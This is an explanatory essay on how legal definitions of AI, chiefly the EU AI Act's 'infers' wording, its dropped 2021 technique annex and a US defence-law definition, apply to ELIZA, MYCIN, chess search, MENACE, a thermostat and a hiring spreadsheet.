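# Testing legal definitions of AI against old and simple systems

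## What a legal definition of AI decides and how to test one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people associate with thinking, such as playing chess or diagnosing an illness. Researchers have used the term since 1955 without agreeing on a definition. That mattered little while the term mostly named a field of research, but a law on AI needs a definition to establish which computer systems it governs. The European Union, several US states, South Korea and Japan have all adopted legal definitions, which differ.

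Lawmakers usually draft with recent products in mind, but a legal definition of AI applies to anything that fits its wording, including very old and simple systems. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, follows a script that anyone can read, and a thermostat compares two temperatures. Nobody disputes how these systems work, so any difficulty in applying a definition to them comes from the definition.

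### Two gates

Most AI laws classify systems in two steps. A scope definition determines whether the law applies to a system. A risk criterion, based on use, effect or size, then determines which of the covered systems are subject to heavier duties.

The scope of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, depends on the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that definition into seven elements. An AI system runs on a machine; it operates with some autonomy; it may adapt after release; it has explicit or implicit objectives; it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs"; those outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions; and they can influence a physical or virtual environment. Adaptiveness is optional, so it excludes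 nothing. Most of the other elements also fit ordinary software, so whether a system counts as AI depends heavily on whether it "infers". *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a 2026 paper on the same definition, cites a commentary on the Act's final text that goes further and treats inference as the only feature separating AI systems from classical software. The meaning of "infers" is still disputed.

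The Act's risk criterion is a set of tests. Article 5 bans certain practices, including social scoring. Article 50 attaches transparency duties to a few kinds of system. "High-risk" systems face the strictest rules short of a ban, and Article 6 defines two groups of them. The first is AI in products, such as machinery, that already need a safety check by an outside body. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the examples of software that sorts CVs for recruiters and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. According to the Commission's *Article 6* page, a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

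The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) opens with the principle that a system must meet the definition of AI in Article 3(1) before its risk is considered, and adds that not every automated decision-making system does. A program that rejects job applicants by a fixed rule may therefore do what Annex III was written to address and still be subject to no obligations under the Act. Compliance tools follow the same order. The questionnaire in *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), built to help practitioners classify their systems, asks whether the user has an AI system before it asks about uses and risks.

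The definition has applied since February 2025, well before the duties it leads to. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Litigants have already invoked the Act over software as ordinary as phone billing. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian telecoms company's claim against a customer who had not paid his bills. The customer argued that the Act covered the company's automatic calculation of his fees, and in November 2024 the Sofia District Court sent the EU's Court of Justice 17 questions about the case.

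### Rules and their purposes

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives legal philosophy's standard example of this problem, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. The facts about roller skates don't settle whether they count as vehicles, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

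The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule should keep the memorial out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose.

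That argument is useful here even if it isn't settled. Whether the words cover the truck is a separate question from whether they should, and anyone testing a definition has to answer both without letting one answer influence the other.

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, provides terms for comparing legal definitions. He describes a rule as a generalisation that stands in for a background justification. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen serves the aim that only responsible people should drive. Because age is an imperfect sign of responsibility, the rule is over-inclusive, barring some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well, and under-inclusive, admitting some adults who drive badly. His second example is a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign, which excludes a well-behaved guide dog but, read literally, does not exclude bears or pigs.

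A scope definition in an AI law is over-inclusive when it covers systems that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it misses systems that the purpose does give reason to regulate. The same wording could therefore be far too wide in a statute against unfair lending but adequate in a statute that funds AI research, where covering a chess program does no harm.

Any rule will fit its purpose imperfectly in some cases. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing the book where Schauer worked out his theory, notes that he does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. For him, a rule counts as a rule only if officials follow it even where it fits its purpose badly. The alternative is to decide each case on its merits and treat the rule as a rough guide. The European Commission leans towards that alternative when it writes that the definition "should not be applied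 mechanically" and that no exhaustive list of systems inside or outside it is possible. Case-by-case judgement removes some bad results, but it also makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether the definition covers its systems. Letting companies know this is a large part of a definition's purpose.

### Six requirements

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett gives the most systematic answer to how much misfit is too much. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), which he revised after the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, he drew six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and graded existing definitions of AI against them.

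| Requirement | What it asks of a definition | Schuett's grade for existing AI definitions |
|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusion | Leave out cases that do not need regulation, given the law's objective | Fails: game-playing agents fall inside |
| No under-inclusion | Take in the cases that do need it | Fails in part: a definition that turns on achieving goals omits a driverless car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians |
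| Precision | Allow a clear yes or no for each case | Fails: many definitions lean on "intelligence", itself a disputed word |
| Understandability | Follow ordinary usage, so that non-experts can apply it | Debatable |
| Practicability | Allow a decision with little effort, from information people usually have | Debatable |
| Flexibility | Survive technical progress | Passes: some definitions are decades old |

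Schuett bases some of the requirements on legal principles and others only on good legislative practice. He traces the ban on over-inclusion to the principle of proportionality, under which EU action may not exceed what its objectives require. He traces precision and understandability to legal certainty and to the American doctrine under which courts strike down hopelessly vague statutes. Practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice in his account. The requirements also conflict, since a definition broad enough to remain applicable as technology changes tends to be less precise.

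He considers the objection that courts manage with vague words in many statutes, but replies that vagueness comes in degrees and "AI" is extremely vague. He adds that leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. He prefers to regulate particular risks and drop the word "AI" from the scope of the law.

Schuett's grades deserve some caution, because he calls them "necessarily subjective" and gives them to many definitions at once, from a 1969 formulation by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky to the Commission's 2021 draft. That draft relied on a list of techniques that the final Article 3(1) does not contain. His result therefore gives good reason to suspect any given AI law, but it cannot show which clause is at fault or whether the newer wording does better. Answering those questions requires a clause-by-clause test.

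### The test

The procedure has four steps.

1. State the facts of a known system: what goes in, what the program does with it, what comes out, and whether people wrote its rules or the system derived them from data.
2. Apply each clause of the definition to those facts, one at a time.
3. Record a verdict. "Inside" means that the wording covers the system, "outside" that it does not, and "unclear" that the wording does not settle the matter.
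4. Compare the verdict with two yardsticks: whether specialists called the system AI, and whether it can cause the harm that the law addresses.

An "unclear" verdict places a system in Hart's penumbra, where it is uncertain whether a rule's words apply. Lawyers arguing over a modern neural network may be unsure what the definition means or what the network does. When a program follows a published script, they can see what it does. If the verdict is still unclear, the definition is not precise enough to meet Schuett's requirement.

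What specialists called a system is evidence of ordinary usage, so it helps test whether people can understand the definition. The test should use what they called the system when it was new, because the label may be dropped later. Schuett quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's complaint that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". A system's capacity for harm helps test whether the definition is over-inclusive or under-inclusive for the law's purpose. That capacity depends on use as well as design. The same spreadsheet is harmless when it adds up a shopping list but could harm a family if it miscalculates their welfare payments.

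A classical chess program shows how specialist usage and a law's purpose can lead to different answers about what counts as AI. The program looks ahead through possible moves, scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest replies. Specialists have counted such programs as AI since the early days of the field. But the AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a chess program endangers none of them. Schuett names game-playing agents as systems "clearly not in need of regulation". The European Commission's guidelines put this kind of chess program outside the definition, which fits the Act's purpose but not specialist usage. A hand-made formula that decides who gets a loan creates the opposite conflict, because few specialists would call it AI but it can plainly hurt someone.

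Where the harm and usage yardsticks disagree, the harm yardstick should decide whether a definition is too broad or too narrow, since that depends on the law's purpose. A clash with ordinary usage is a lesser fault, but it still matters because people who cannot guess from the word "AI" what an AI law covers will not know to check whether it applies to them.

These tests show how a definition's wording applies to a historical machine, but they do not establish that machine's legal position. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A verdict of "inside" means that a program working the same way, released today, would meet the definition. For the EU, even that verdict is provisional, because the Commission's guidelines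 are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The case for defining AI broadly

Defenders of broad definitions have a good answer to the chess program, which is that it matters little if the definition covers it. The European Commission points out in its guidelines that the "vast majority" of systems meeting Article 3(1) will face no regulatory requirements under the Act, because its bans and duties apply only to those posing the most significant risks. On this view, the scope definition can be broad because the risk criterion determines which systems face those requirements.

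The argument is stronger than it first looks because one kind of error is easier to correct than the other. The risk criterion can still release a harmless system that the scope definition covers, but it is never applied to a harmful system that the definition leaves out. Schauer noticed a similar imbalance in the restaurant example. An official who admits the guide dog seems to claim less power than one who extends the dog ban to bears, although Schauer cautioned that this impression depends on a particular view of which official errors are worse.

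Breadth also makes a definition more durable. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces the official explanation of the definition in the Council of Europe's AI convention, a definition that closely resembles the EU's. The convention's drafters wanted a definition precise enough for legal certainty but "sufficiently abstract and flexible to stay valid despite future technological developments".

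EU legislators have since acted as the defence would predict. In July 2026 they narrowed the term "safety component", one of the routes into the high-risk class, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They reasoned that the old wording risked extending the class beyond what the Act's risk-based approach justified. They left the scope definition unchanged, as the amending articles in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirm. The amendment also shows that a risk criterion can itself be over-inclusive, so how much harm a broad scope definition does depends on the risk test that follows it.

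Even a harmless system brings some duties if it meets the Act's definition of AI. Article 4 requires everyone who provides or deploys an AI system, whatever its risk, to attend to their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this into a duty to take supporting measures, with no guaranteed level of knowledge, but it still applies to a firm whose only AI system is harmless. This defence of a broad definition also works only for laws that have a risk criterion. If a statute attaches its duties directly to its scope definition, they apply to every system the definition covers by accident.

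## The six test systems and how they work

Legal definitions of AI refer to properties such as learning, reasoning, autonomy and influence on people or surroundings. Modern AI products often have all of these, so it is hard to tell which one makes a product meet a definition. Each of the six test systems is simpler and clearly shows one such property, with few of the others.

| System | Period | Property it isolates |
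|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, a chatbot | 1960s | Conversing without learning |
| MYCIN, a medical adviser | 1970s | Reasoning from knowledge that people encoded |
| Minimax chess program, with Deep Blue as the strong case | Deep Blue: 1997 | Searching ahead for the best choice |
| MENACE, a set of matchboxes | 1960s | Learning without a computer |
| Thermostat | Older than computers | Acting alone on its surroundings |
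| Hiring spreadsheet | Any | Settling something that matters to a person |

The makers of ELIZA, MYCIN, Deep Blue and MENACE published accounts of how these systems work. A thermostat is so simple that it hardly needs one, and the hiring spreadsheet is an invented example with simple numbers.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built ELIZA so that people could converse with a computer in ordinary English through a typewriter. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a general program that rearranges text and a separate "script" that contains the keywords and rules for one kind of conversation. The script can be replaced to change the conversation without altering the program. By 1966 there were scripts in English, Welsh and German, and the largest list of keywords had about 50 entries.

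The only serious scripts at that time made ELIZA respond roughly like a psychotherapist who turns patients' statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" will assume the psychiatrist has a reason for asking.

The script contains patterns, which Weizenbaum calls decomposition rules, and reply templates, which he calls reassembly rules. He illustrates how they work together with the input "You are very helpful".

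1. The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its list of keywords. It finds "you" and replaces it with "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first pattern listed under that keyword, which requires the words "I remind you of". The sentence does not contain them, so the pattern fails.
3. It tries the next pattern, (0 I are 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words. This one fits and splits the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
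4. It takes a template that belongs to the pattern, "What makes you think I am 4", and puts the fourth part in place of the number. It prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".
5. It marks that template as used. The next time the pattern fits, the program takes the next template on the list, and it starts again only when it has used them all.

Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" can be keywords. If the program replied to "I", it would print something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher, so the program prints "Who in particular are you thinking of". When a sentence has no keyword, the program prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returns to a stored statement the user typed earlier about "my" family or life.

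ELIZA's replies depend on what happened earlier in the conversation, but its rules change only when a person edits the script. Weizenbaum named the program after the flower girl in *Pygmalion* because a "teacher" could keep improving its language. He wanted a later version to learn from conversation and to make inferences. For example, if a man said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, that version could conclude that he was widowed or divorced. The 1966 program therefore did not infer anything about its users in Weizenbaum's sense of the word. Whether it "infers" in the legal sense is a harder question, because the EU's definition refers to inferring how to generate outputs.

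Anyone can now check Weizenbaum's description of ELIZA against the program. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) report finding an original printout in his archive at MIT, containing nearly all of the code and an early psychotherapist script. They ran the program on a restored version of the operating system he wrote it for, and released everything as open source.

### MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules obtained from human specialists. It advised doctors on which bacteria were probably making a patient ill and which drugs to prescribe. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes an original set of 200 rules, which had grown to almost 500 by 1978. Under one rule, if a bacterium has not been firmly identified but is gram-negative on a standard stain, rod-shaped, and able to grow in the presence of oxygen, there is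 "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the family *Enterobacteriaceae*.

The program applies its rules by backward chaining, starting from the question it has to answer and working back to the facts it needs. A consultation runs roughly as follows.

1. The program starts with a goal rule. If some organism requires treatment, it should list the drugs that might work and choose the best.
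2. To apply that rule, it has to establish whether any organism requires treatment. It looks for rules that reach this conclusion and finds one about organisms associated with significant disease.
3. That rule raises the question of whether the organism is significant. According to another rule, it probably is if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
4. No rule can work out where the sample came from, so the program puts that question to the doctor.

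For laboratory results, the program reverses this order, asking the doctor first and using its rules only if the doctor doesn't know. When one condition of a rule fails, the program drops the rule and doesn't ask about the remaining conditions, so each patient gets a different series of questions. The developers wrote the rules one at a time, and the program links them during the consultation, so nobody planned these series in advance. If the doctor types WHY, the program explains its question by citing the rules behind it.

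Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN gives each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). The specialist who supplied a rule also supplied its factor. If the rule's conditions are themselves uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the factor by their certainty. For example, a rule with a factor of 0.8 contributes 0.4 when the certainty of its conditions is 0.5.

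When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, the program combines them as

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

If one rule supports streptococcus at 0.7 and another at 0.4, the combined value is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.3 before certainty, and the second closes 40% of it. The order makes no difference, since 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 is also 0.82. Further supporting evidence cannot raise the total above 1.

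The result looks like a probability, but Shortliffe's design had doctors enter their own certainty as a whole number between −10 and 10, partly to discourage that reading. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them, and proposed a new definition. MYCIN did not derive its numbers from patient records, which is the important fact for a legal test. A doctor could not have told from a score of 0.82 alone whether it came from data or from a specialist's judgement.

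Shortliffe regularly says that MYCIN infers things, and the program's records separate the values it inferred from those the doctor typed in. He uses "infer" for the kind of reasoning that Weizenbaum said ELIZA lacked. MYCIN is therefore the strongest case for the view that a program can infer without learning.

### Minimax and Deep Blue

The classical chess program from the previous section uses a method called minimax. Its evaluation formula might count a pawn as 100 points and stronger pieces as more, with adjustments for things like king safety.

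Suppose the program can choose between two moves, A and B. The opponent has two replies to A, which lead to positions worth +300 and −500 to the program. The two replies to B lead to positions worth +50 and 0. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth −500 and B is worth 0. The program plays B, even though A could have led to the best position of the four. A real program repeats this reasoning many moves deep.

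Programmers save time with a shortcut. If the program has already found that B guarantees 0 and then finds that one reply to A leads to −500, it can ignore every other reply to A. The shortcut never changes the value of the chosen move, and it lets the same computer look further ahead.

IBM's Deep Blue used this approach on a huge scale, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, credit its success to several factors, including a specialised chess chip, many processors working in parallel and a strong emphasis on searching some lines of play more deeply than others. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, reports that it examined 200 million positions a second, compared with about two for Kasparov.

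Deep Blue combined search and a hand-written formula with data from recorded games. From a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, the system automatically computed a score for each move that players had tried in several million opening positions. A move scored higher if strong players had chosen it often, chosen it recently or won with it. Deep Blue used these scores as bonuses and penalties during its search. A bonus could be worth as much as half a pawn, and when one was unusually large, the machine could play the move without searching. In the second game of the 1997 match, the first nine moves came from a conventional book of openings and the next eight came from these scores.

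The team also experimented with fitting the evaluation formula to recorded games, adjusting it so that a shallow search would predict as many grandmaster moves as possible. This was very difficult because the formula had so many adjustable values, but the results guided the team in designing the program. Data therefore directly affected Deep Blue's openings, while its documented effect on the evaluation formula was mainly indirect, by guiding the designers.

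A textbook minimax chess program is purely rule-based because it learns nothing from data. Deep Blue is only partly rule-based, so a verdict on the textbook program does not automatically apply to it.

### MENACE

Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, built MENACE (the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine), a learning machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads. It plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moves first. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, counts 287 positions that the first player can face, treating rotations and mirror images as the same. Each position has its own box, with a drawing of the board on the front. Chalkdust's *Menace* gives 304 boxes, but the method is the same.

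Each colour of bead stands for a square on the board. To find MENACE's move, a person takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The beads roll to the front, where a V-shaped partition separates the first to arrive. The colour of that bead gives the move. The person plays it on the board, makes their own move in reply and finds the box for the new position.

MENACE learns after each game. If it lost, the person removes the bead it played from each box used in the game. If it drew, each of those boxes gets one extra bead of the colour played. If it won, each gets three.

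Because the board is symmetrical, MENACE has only three distinct opening moves: the centre, a corner or the middle of a side. The box starts with four beads for each, so the centre has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. If MENACE opens in the centre and wins, the box has seven centre beads out of 15, and the chance rises to 47%. If it loses, the box has three centre beads out of 11, and the chance falls to 27%.

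Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads of each colour, and those for MENACE's fourth move start with just one of each, so a single loss can remove a move for good. Michie intended late moves to change fastest, because a mistake near the end is more likely to have caused the defeat.

The person who runs the machine needs to know the rules of the game and the result, but no strategy. Michie also had a program written to simulate the method on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played about one game a second. When both sides learned, they played at close to expert level after a few hundred games. Learning against an opponent who moved at random worked less well, and neither of two trial runs produced a player that never made mistakes. Michie thought the rewards and punishments were probably too strong, so early results had too much influence on later play.

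The matchbox version and the Pegasus program differ in some details of how they adjust the odds, but both learn by trial and error. Only the Pegasus program runs on a computer, so the pair can be used to test whether a legal definition depends on what a system does or on the equipment it uses.

### The thermostat

A basic thermostat connects a temperature sensor to a switch. If a household sets it to 20 degrees, for example, it turns the heating on when the room falls below 19.5 degrees and off when the room rises above 20.5. In between, it leaves the heating as it was, which stops the switch from flickering on and off. The heating warms the air that the sensor measures, so the thermostat's own action affects what it does next. The test uses this simple kind, not newer models that learn a household's habits.

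The household sets the temperature once, and the thermostat then acts for months without further instructions or approval of each change. ELIZA, MYCIN and the spreadsheet only display text or numbers, and even Deep Blue needed a person to move the pieces on the board.

The thermostat has a place in the philosophy of AI because of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that it is sometimes correct to attribute beliefs and wants to a machine, if we do so conservatively. On this view, a thermostat could have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. McCarthy thought such descriptions were most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, like thermostats, and most useful for those whose structure we know very incompletely.

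The philosopher John Searle disagreed, calling McCarthy's claim his favourite in "the literature of exaggerated claims" made for computers, in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). The two men agreed on how a thermostat works but not on whether it believes anything. Laws that define AI in mental terms could produce the same disagreement in court, and more technical evidence would not resolve it.

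### The hiring spreadsheet

Suppose an employer scores each job applicant from 0 to 100 on a skills test, relevant experience and a written application. A spreadsheet multiplies the scores by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and adds the results. Applicants with a total of at least 70 get an interview.

An applicant with scores of 80, 60 and 70 gets

0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 40 + 18 + 14 = 72

and receives an invitation. If the employer had given experience a weight of 0.5 and the skills test 0.3, the same applicant would have got 24 + 30 + 14 = 68 and a rejection. The employer's choice of weights changed the result, although nothing about the applicant was different.

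Human judgement also enters through the scores, since someone has to mark the written application. Once the scores are entered, the spreadsheet applies the weights however unfair they are, and a busy recruiter may never look at anyone below the cut-off. In this version the employer picked the weights by hand. A version with weights fitted to data on past employees could look identical on the screen, but it raises the question of whether the fitting counts as learning.

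The spreadsheet's last step is much like the thermostat's, as both compare a number with a limit and give one of two results. Their mechanisms are about equally simple, but the thermostat controls a boiler, while the spreadsheet can leave someone without a job. They will be hard to tell apart under a definition based only on how a system works.

### What specialists called them

Specialists treated four of the six as AI when they were new. Michie presented MENACE as a small part of "the problem of artificial intelligence", which he described as reducing human thought processes, such as learning from experience, to elementary operations of arithmetic and logic. Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA as an example from "heuristic programming and artificial intelligence", although he hoped that explaining it would lead readers to see it as a curio rather than as "intelligent".

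Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) described MYCIN in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, a memo of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The laboratory's name alone is weak evidence that MYCIN was considered AI, but Shortliffe also described its method of storing facts as common "within the AI field".

Of the six systems, the chess program is most clearly labelled AI. Four years after Deep Blue's victory, Schaeffer wrote in the magazine of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that computer games were one of the field's "most successful and visible results". But AI researchers did not readily accept that searching deeper could make up for a lack of chess knowledge, even after the championship playoff described in *Computer Chess and Search*. In that playoff Belle, a program that relied on deep search, convincingly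 beat one of the last programs to discard unpromising moves early.

The thermostat and the spreadsheet have no comparable history in AI research. McCarthy attributed beliefs to thermostats but did not present them as a product of AI research, and a clerk could do the spreadsheet's calculation on paper.

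## Definitions by technique and by likeness to human intelligence

The EU's final definition of AI depends on whether a system "infers". The European Commission first proposed a more concrete definition based on a list of techniques. Lawmakers in the United States, South Korea and Japan have instead defined AI by its likeness to human intelligence.

### The list in Annex I

The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 covered only software. Its developers had to have used at least one technique from an annex, and the software had to be able to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that served human-defined objectives and influenced its environment. The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three groups:

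- (a) machine learning, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) and deep learning;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including knowledge bases, inference engines, symbolic reasoning and expert systems;
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

Salvatore Scalzo, a Commission official, presented the reasoning in a set of slides. The Commission wanted a definition that covered all AI, including older symbolic AI, and was neutral enough to cover techniques not yet developed. It added the list for legal certainty.

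The best argument for a list of techniques is certainty, because a company usually knows how it built its product even if it doesn't know whether the product is intelligent. The Commission could also have updated the annex on its own, without reopening the whole Act.

| System | Verdict under the 2021 draft | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Unclear | "knowledge-based" |
| MYCIN | Inside | "expert systems" |
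| Minimax chess program | Inside | "search" |
| MENACE, matchboxes | Outside | "software" |
| MENACE, Pegasus program | Inside | "reinforcement learning" |
| Thermostat | Outside | "software" |
| Hiring spreadsheet, weights set by hand | Unclear | "statistical approaches" |
| Hiring spreadsheet, weights fitted to data | Inside | "statistical approaches" |

The list works well for techniques with settled names. MYCIN clearly qualifies, as does minimax, a textbook search method. Deep Blue would qualify both for its search and for its opening scores, which came from statistics on grandmaster games.

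The two versions of MENACE are classified differently because only one is software. Glauner (2021), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, also noted that the draft left out AI built purely in hardware. The Commission had chosen the word "software" to match other EU laws, such as the one on medical devices.

ELIZA's separate script closely resembles an expert system's rules, but it covers how to word replies, not psychotherapy, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it counts as knowledge.

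Whether the spreadsheet counts as AI depends on group (c). The spreadsheet's weights add up to 1, so an applicant's total is a weighted mean of three scores. A mean is a statistic, but it is debatable whether calculating one is a "statistical approach".

### The complaint that everything was AI

Glauner thought the definition in the draft AI Act was too broad. He said it would classify software that computes the mean of some numbers as AI, and concluded that it covered almost all existing and future software. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, read the draft in a similar way in *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope of the AI Act* (2021), giving the example of an Excel sheet with a statistical formula. Unlike Glauner, AlgorithmWatch wanted the definition to stay broad.

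Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, identified group (c) as the problem. Machine learning relies on statistics, search and optimisation, but so does almost every other kind of software.

Glauner also warned that every company using any software would face unforeseeable risks. That is less convincing, because the draft's heavy duties applied only to certain uses, and averaging rainfall figures was not one of them. The draft did list screening or filtering job applications as a high-risk use, so the hiring spreadsheet would have been high-risk if it counted as AI. That is the right result given the harm the spreadsheet can do, and only group (c) could have brought it under the definition. Deleting the group would have excluded both the spreadsheet and the rainfall program.

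### How the list disappeared

The Commission began to retreat from its definition within months. AlgorithmWatch reported that in the summer of 2021 Commission staff told operators of public-sector systems that AI meant only systems where humans did not influence the rules, and that expert systems, which the annex explicitly named, were not AI.

AlgorithmWatch then asked about real cases. Austria's employment agency had scored jobseekers on about a dozen weighted variables, including gender, age and nationality, to decide who could have training. A Commission spokesperson thought this fell under the definition because a statistical regression on past data had produced the weights. The French welfare agency CNAF calculates payments with millions of lines of old code that apply rules people wrote. The staff did not read the definition as covering that code, although AlgorithmWatch had found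 that it could automatically create illegitimate debts for recipients. The Austrian system matches the fitted version of the hiring spreadsheet and the French one matches the hand-set version, and both kinds of program could harm people.

The member states in the Council also wanted a narrower law. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency drafted a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It kept the annex, with a review every 24 months, but added that a system must be able to determine how to achieve its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The presidency said it wanted to exclude traditional software that people do not normally consider AI.

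A year later the member states deleted the annex and the Commission's power to amend it. Their agreed position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), put machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches into the definition itself and explained both in recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help interpret an EU law. The Council wanted clear criteria for distinguishing AI from "more classical software systems".

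The list covers MYCIN, but it is unclear whether this version does. One recital gives expert systems as an example of a logic- and knowledge-based approach and describes their knowledge as usually the work of human experts. Another excludes any system that "uses rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and people wrote all of MYCIN's rules. A lawyer could reconcile the two passages by arguing that MYCIN does more than execute its rules, since it works out how to link them, but neither passage makes that distinction.

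Group (c) did not disappear entirely either. Trincado Castán points out that logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and search reappeared in the recitals as examples of the two remaining approaches. He thought the Council meant to cover such methods only where developers used them to build a machine-learning or knowledge-based system, but there was still a risk that the definition would cover basic software.

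In June 2023, the European Parliament also deleted the annex and named no techniques in its place. It wanted to align the Act with the work of international organisations, particularly the 2019 definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both legislators opposed a separate list, so the final Act had none and relied on the inference wording.

Even a well-drafted list would have given companies a reason to avoid the techniques on it. AlgorithmWatch cites Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who feared that defining AI as machine learning might push companies towards expert systems. An employer could also replace fitted weights with hand-picked ones and escape the law without treating any applicant more fairly. Trincado Castán gives the counterargument that a law may single out a technique that carries risks others do not. Machine learning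 can be opaque even to its developers, which supports special rules about explanation and testing but doesn't justify leaving the hand-weighted spreadsheet out of the law, since it can reject the same people for equally bad reasons.

### Five alternatives in US law

The oldest way of defining AI is by its likeness to people. In the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, McCarthy and three colleagues said they aimed to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human did the same.

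Defining AI by its likeness to human intelligence meets two of Schuett's requirements, understandability and flexibility. Someone who knows nothing about programming can see that diagnosing an infection takes thought. The definition still applies when techniques change, since it treats an expert system and a neural network alike if they diagnose the same illness.

The US Congress took this approach in section 238 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The section required the Secretary of Defense to write a strategic plan and coordinate the department's AI work (CNAS, *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI*, 2018). According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the US government had no official definition of AI at the time. Congress ordered the Secretary to produce one within a year and supplied a separate definition for use in the section.

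That definition, in subsection (g), appears in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*. It has five alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one of them:

1. an artificial system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances with little human oversight, or one that can learn from experience and gets better when exposed to data sets;
2. a system, in software, hardware or another form, that can solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action";
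3. a system designed to think or act like a human, with neural networks and cognitive architectures (computer models of how a mind is organised) as examples;
4. a set of techniques, machine learning among them, "designed to approximate a cognitive task";
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning and deciding.

MENACE meets the first alternative. The wording covers any artificial system, including one made of matchboxes, and the beads record the results of past games in a way that improves later play. The only doubt is whether a series of games is a "data set". If it is not, the clause also excludes modern programs that learn by playing against themselves, which Congress is very unlikely to have intended.

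As worded, the first half of the same alternative covers the thermostat, which works for months without supervision under varying and unpredictable conditions, such as changes in the weather and people leaving windows open.

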